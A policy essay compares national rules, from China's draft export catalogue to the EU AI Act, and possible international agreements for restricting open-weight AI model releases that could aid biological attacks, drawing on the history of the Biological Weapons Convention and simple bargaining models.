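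The Act does not make developers wait for approval either. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Early notification can let officials act before release. If they act afterwards, they can remove a hosted model from the European market, but a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

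| Rule | Main trigger | Duty before release | Power to stop publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft catalogue | 10²⁶ calculations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Export licence, automatic for open-source releases | Yes, if officials refuse the licence |
| US export controls | An order or a listed technology | Licence for controlled transfers | Doubtful, because published technology is exempt |
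| US order of 2 June 2026 | Developer's choice to take part | Voluntary testing | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Published report, plus risk assessments from large developers | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations | Notification, evaluation and risk reduction | Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal |

Of these, the Chinese draft comes closest to requiring every powerful open-weight model to pass a check before release, but the ministry has also promised to approve such models almost automatically.

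### What a large market can change

A government can influence foreign developers by setting conditions for doing business on its territory. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Suppose a company earns €1 billion a year from a hosted model, including €200 million in the EU. Meeting a new European safety rule would cost €50 million a year, so the company would rather comply than leave the EU market. Keeping a separate version for users elsewhere, without the safety changes, would cost another €20 million. Unless that version brought in at least €20 million more than the safer one would, the company would apply the European rule worldwide, and a user in Brazil would get the safer model without any Brazilian law.

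AI companies can sometimes comply with one market's rules without changing what they offer elsewhere. A provider of a hosted model can switch on a filter for European customers only. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, while the weights remained available elsewhere. Changes to training are much harder to confine to one market. If a developer leaves dangerous biological data out of training to satisfy one market's rules, customers everywhere get a model trained without that data unless the developer pays to train a second one.

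Market pressure works only on developers that want something from the market. The AI Act formally applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. But a foreign group that releases its weights for free and has no customers, staff or bank account in Europe can ignore a fine, because the Commission has no practical way to collect it. European governments might still have some influence through research grants, or through websites and cloud companies on their territory that distribute the weights.

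Chinese developers are between these extremes. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services, so American officials could set conditions on that business. China's draft could weaken this influence if it discouraged partnerships with foreign cloud companies but still let developers publish their weights. Chinese models would then continue to spread without passing through businesses that Western governments can regulate.

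### Testing the rules on two models

A hypothetical open-weight model exceeds every threshold. It has 3 trillion parameters, was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, and leads the world rankings. Its developer's tests suggest that it could help a novice with dangerous laboratory work.

A developer in California would have to publish a report and follow its own safety framework, but would not need permission to release the weights. A developer in Paris would have to notify the Commission and evaluate and reduce the danger, and officials could order it to withhold the model. A developer in Shanghai, under the draft, would apply for a licence and probably receive one immediately. A developer in a country with no such rules, and with no business in the other three places, could release the weights without meeting any of these requirements.

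The rules would still do some good. Chinese and European officials would probably know about the model before its release, and the Californian report would alert everyone else when it came out. Officials could use any advance notice to give companies that screen DNA orders time to prepare. If the model were hosted, European officials could also order it off their market. But only officials in Paris and Shanghai would have clear legal power to stop the weights from becoming public, and those in Shanghai would have to abandon the promised automatic approval.

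Suppose a university trains a small biological design tool on public data, with 500 million parameters and 10²¹ calculations. The number of calculations is a hundred-thousandth of the Chinese and Californian thresholds and a ten-thousandth of the European one. The tool is also too specialised to count as a general-purpose model under the Californian and European laws, and the AI Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research. The American testing scheme is voluntary. The university would not have to tell any officials about the tool before releasing it, even if it were more useful to an attacker than the frontier model.

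China's draft might cover the tool, because it could be in the global top ten for some specialised task. However, the entry is for large models, and 500 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Even if officials decided that the entry applied, an open-source release would qualify for an automatic licence.

The ban on exporting certain pathogen techniques is more promising because it depends on what a technology does rather than on a model's size. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for other biomedical platforms and products do not apply to the ban. But descriptions of the ban refer to laboratory methods, so officials would have to decide whether it also covers software that designs changes to a pathogen.

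If the United States and China both adopted a clear rule of that kind, it would restrict access to biological tools less than access to frontier models, because so many other countries produce biological tools. Suppose 40 research groups could each publish the same dangerous tool about once every five years, and 24 of them are in those two countries. The average wait for the tool would be 1.5 months without restrictions and 3.75 months if both countries stopped all their groups from publishing.

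## What would an international agreement add, and what would it need?

National rules last only as long as each government wants to keep them. China could approve every licence automatically, and the United States could drop its voluntary testing scheme, without either breaking a promise to the other. In an international agreement, governments make promises to each other, so each can complain if another breaks them and sometimes has a right to check whether they are being kept.

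The simplest thing an international agreement could add is a common threshold. The European Union and California start regulating models at different amounts of training computation, and neither threshold measures danger. Governments could instead agree on a shared test, such as a set of unpublished laboratory questions with one pass mark, so that results from Shanghai and London would be comparable.

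Assuring governments that others will comply is harder. In an invented example, two governments each gain 10 if both hold back a dangerous model. A government that holds back alone loses 5, because the model becomes public anyway and its own company loses customers. A government that publishes gets 0 whatever the other does. Each should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will, and an agreement with a way to check compliance could give it that confidence. If publishing while the other holds back instead gains 12, each government does better by publishing whatever it expects the other to do, so the agreement needs a penalty for publishing. A penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice as long as the other government also holds back, and a penalty above 5 makes it the better choice whatever the other does.

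Members can also act together against a country that stays outside. If only American cloud companies refuse to train a dangerous model for a foreign developer, the developer can go to a Chinese company. If Chinese companies also refuse, it has far fewer options. But members have to act before the developer publishes the model's weights, because later sanctions cannot undo the release.

Most national rules don't cover small developers, and many of these developers work in countries with no agency able to test a biological model. An agreement could control tools based on what they do, regardless of their size, and fund laboratories in a few member countries to test tools for the other members.

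### Where the US–China talks stand

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

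In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China's official account promised more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times). The most specific result was an agreement, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement from the talks included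 this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

Trump then gave two rather different accounts of his policy. In Shenzhen he told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. The next day in Washington he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

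The two governments have announced no limits on releasing models. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected comes closest, but the reported results of the Shenzhen meeting do not include such an exchange. Even if it happened, a government could learn better tests and still allow every release. The incident channel could help after a release. If American testers found that a newly published model gave accurate help with a dangerous virus, they could warn Beijing the same day, and both governments could alert the companies that screen DNA orders.

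The talks also depend on US-China relations, which could easily worsen. Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names two other dangers, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, China may ask for something in return for its help, such as chips.

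Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to adopt a "pact" of common AI standards at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what form the pact would take. Burnham would need the United States and China to approve it, and was expected to begin with private talks when he took over the G20 presidency in December 2026.

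### Three possible designs

An agreement on releases could take several forms. The United States and China could agree to test open-weight models before publication. A larger group of countries could control a shared list of tools and data, as the Australia Group does for chemicals and pathogens. Or governments could restrict the training of powerful AI everywhere, under a treaty like the one that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025.

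| Design | Who must join | What members check | How a small biological tool could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China testing | The two governments and their leading developers | Test results before release and the weights afterwards | A university or a third country publishes it |
| Supplier group | The main sources of tools, data and hosting | Each other's refusals of access | Its developer publishes it before members list it |
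| MIRI treaty | The United States and China first, then nearly every country | Chips, training runs and AI research | Its training takes fewer than 10²² calculations |

Under a US–China testing agreement, each government would test its own developers' models with an agreed method and tell the other the result before the developer released the weights. Neither government would have to hand over an unreleased model, which the other country's companies might copy. The developer could register a fingerprint of the tested file, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. After publication, anyone could compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the developer had released the tested version.

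The other government could then download the weights and repeat the test. If Chinese officials had reported a dangerous model as safe, American testers could find out within days or weeks. The model would already be public, but Chinese officials would find it harder to mislead the United States again. China would be less able to check American results, because outsiders can't download the weights of the leading American models, and safeguards on the hosted versions limit what they can test.

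The two governments would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. An agreement only to share results would leave each free to publish the model anyway. Sharing a biology test also carries a risk, because an attacker could use a list of the questions that matter most to an attack. The governments might share scoring methods and a few harmless sample questions and keep the most sensitive questions to themselves, but their results would then be harder to compare.

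The biggest gap is coverage. An agreement between two governments about a few companies would not affect a Canadian university and might not affect an American one.

A supplier group could include Canada, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and other countries where developers build biological tools. Members would agree on which tools and unpublished datasets need a licence, and tell each other when they refused an applicant. China is not in the Australia Group, so a supplier group that grew out of it would lack an important member. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, and a new group with the same rule might take months to add a tool to its list.

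Telling other countries about refused applications would help only where people have to apply for access. If a laboratory posts a model's weights on the day it finishes a paper, officials may not yet have heard of the model, unless a grant required the laboratory to report the project.

The MIRI treaty would go much further than either of these arrangements. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' influence to bring in nearly all the others. Governments could use sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports to pressure countries that refused to join, and the draft allows members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

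The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The drafters estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using current AI, but nobody could train another model on that scale. To enforce the limits, members would locate existing chips, track new ones and ban clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

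The treaty would not cover a small biological tool. If each of 16 H100s sustained 400 trillion calculations a second, they could train a tool that needed 10²¹ calculations in less than two days, without approval or monitoring. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²². The largest biological tools took about 10²⁴ calculations or slightly more, and the treaty would prohibit new ones above 10²⁴. Tools between the two thresholds would need approval, but the officials reviewing them would look for progress towards superintelligence. The treaty is the most ambitious of the three designs, yet it could fail to cover a dangerous tool that a modest supplier group would list by name.

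Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse some of the powers involved. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### Why published weights are easier to check than secret work

Inspectors can examine an open-weight model without permission. They can count its parameters, test it with prompts, fine-tune it to see what a malicious user could add, and invite another country to repeat the work. They cannot read the number of training calculations directly from the file, because that number depends on how much data the developer used. This limit is another reason to base an agreement on what a model can do.

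Secret development leaves much less to examine. Scher considers three kinds of violators: governments with hidden data centres, established AI companies, and academics or other small independent groups. He was writing about research towards superintelligence, but biological tools raise similar problems. Eight H100 chips are enough for many useful AI experiments, and he calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Researchers are easier to detect when they test an idea at full scale, which takes many more chips, but the developer of a small biological tool may never need to run such a test.

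Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code for prohibited research and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Testers could look for models that improve faster than a company's declared work can explain. These methods work better for known organisations than hidden ones, and some are not ready for use.

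Governments would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with asylum for an informant's family. A right to inspect may not be enough, because governments may be unwilling to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

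An agreement that limits only publication avoids much of this difficulty, because a developer cannot secretly give a model's weights to everyone, whereas a government can hide the model's training. If a Chinese company broke an agreement by posting a prohibited model, American officials would learn of it at about the same time as everyone else. A private transfer to an allied government, or a theft that the company kept quiet, would be much harder to detect. Members would still need notice before a release, because even a visible breach could not be undone.

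### The ban on biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Britain had proposed a treaty in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. More than 180 countries now belong to it.

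The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but lets them work with dangerous pathogens for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. It did not create an inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and other governments had no right under the Convention to send inspectors. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the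 director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Negotiators began work on an inspection system for biological weapons in 1995. Their draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and allow visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Inspection was technically difficult because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector would have the same difficulty telling the purpose of a biological AI model that predicts how a virus might change.

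This history gives some support to acting first, since Nixon's decision did not prevent a treaty and may have helped to produce one. But it did not win the Soviet Union's trust. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

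Nixon would probably have failed if he had kept the weapons and tried to trade them for inspections. The Soviet Union was also refusing inspections on its territory in the nuclear talks of the time, and the 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. Nixon was also giving up little. His government considered biological weapons of limited use to a country with nuclear arms, and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative. An AI company that withholds its best model, by contrast, loses customers. Nixon's decision is more comparable to withholding a specialised biological tool that has few commercial uses and could help an attacker.

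The Soviet deception is a strong warning against relying on a ban on developing models without inspections to enforce it, but a weaker warning against a similar ban on publishing them. Biopreparat stayed hidden because its products stayed inside the Soviet Union, whereas anyone can see a published model. The Convention's existing rules do not amount to a publication ban, since a university could publish a dual-use tool for medical research without obviously breaking them, even if the tool also helped attackers.

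### Should one country restrict first?

People who favour acting first have other arguments besides Nixon's example. Other governments may copy the first workable test, as the 10²⁶ threshold spread from an American rule to California and to China's draft. Restraint also makes a government's warnings easier to believe. A minister will have little success asking China to withhold a dangerous model if her own country's companies have just published one. If her country leads in AI, holding back also gives negotiators a few months before the capability becomes public.

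Opponents reply that a country that restricts its models without getting anything in return has less to offer in negotiations. The others get the safety benefit without doing anything, and their developers gain customers. Holdouts can then demand more for joining, because the last members of an agreement add the most delay. Bessent has argued, in the remarks The Straits Times reported on 20 November, that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues want far more restraint than Bessent does, but they also see little value in one country acting alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did.

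The argument that a country loses bargaining leverage by restricting its own AI releases is much stronger against a broad restriction than a narrow one. Threatening to publish a dangerous biological model is a poor bargaining tactic, because a country that carried out the threat would endanger its own people and could no longer offer to withhold the model. The United States can withhold such a model and still bargain with chips, rented computing power and access to its market. But if it restricts a wide range of useful models, its companies may lose enough foreign business to weaken its bargaining position.

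China might agree to test its open models in return for more chips, but those chips would help its developers catch up sooner and shorten the delay that any later American restriction could cause. The United States does not seem to be offering this trade. According to KJZZ, Trump said after the summit that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept it getting none.

China faces the same choice. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China could delay public access by restricting their release, even if the United States did nothing. Chinese companies would also lose one of their main attractions to foreign users.

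A government can limit its losses by making restraint temporary. Country A might withhold a model for three months and promise to continue only if country B starts testing its own models. This approach suits a model whose danger is uncertain. If A knows the model is dangerous, B has good reason to doubt that A would publish it after three months.

### The months lost while negotiating

The Biological Weapons Convention was signed more than 28 months after Nixon's announcement and came into force almost three years after that. Later talks on inspections lasted six and a half years and produced no agreement. Burnham's pact would take about a year on his timetable. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, so even a quick negotiation could last longer than the lead that makes one country's restraint useful.

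Suppose A reaches new levels of dangerous capability at months 0, 12 and 24, and B reaches them four months later, at months 4, 16 and 28. B publishes each one unless an agreement is in force. Talks begin at month 0. If they take a year, the agreement comes too late for the first level but can stop B from publishing the second and third. If they take as long as the Convention took to reach signature, B will publish all three.

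The table gives the chance that talks produce an agreement before each level becomes public, assuming they are equally likely to succeed in any month. In the last row, B bargains more slowly because A has already given it what it wanted.

| What A does during the talks | Average length of talks | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes each model at once | 12 months | 0% | 63% | 86% |
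| Withholds its models | 12 months | 28% | 74% | 90% |
| Withholds its models, and B slows down | 24 months | 15% | 49% | 69% |

If A's restraint has no effect on the talks, it improves the chances at every level. On average, about 1.1 of the three levels become public before an agreement, compared with 1.5 if A publishes. If restraint doubles the length of the talks, the average rises to about 1.7, which is worse than if A publishes. The two policies give the same average when restraint lengthens the talks from 12 months to about 20. This calculation leaves out the four months of delay that restraint adds at each level even when the talks fail, so A could accept somewhat longer talks and still do better than by publishing.
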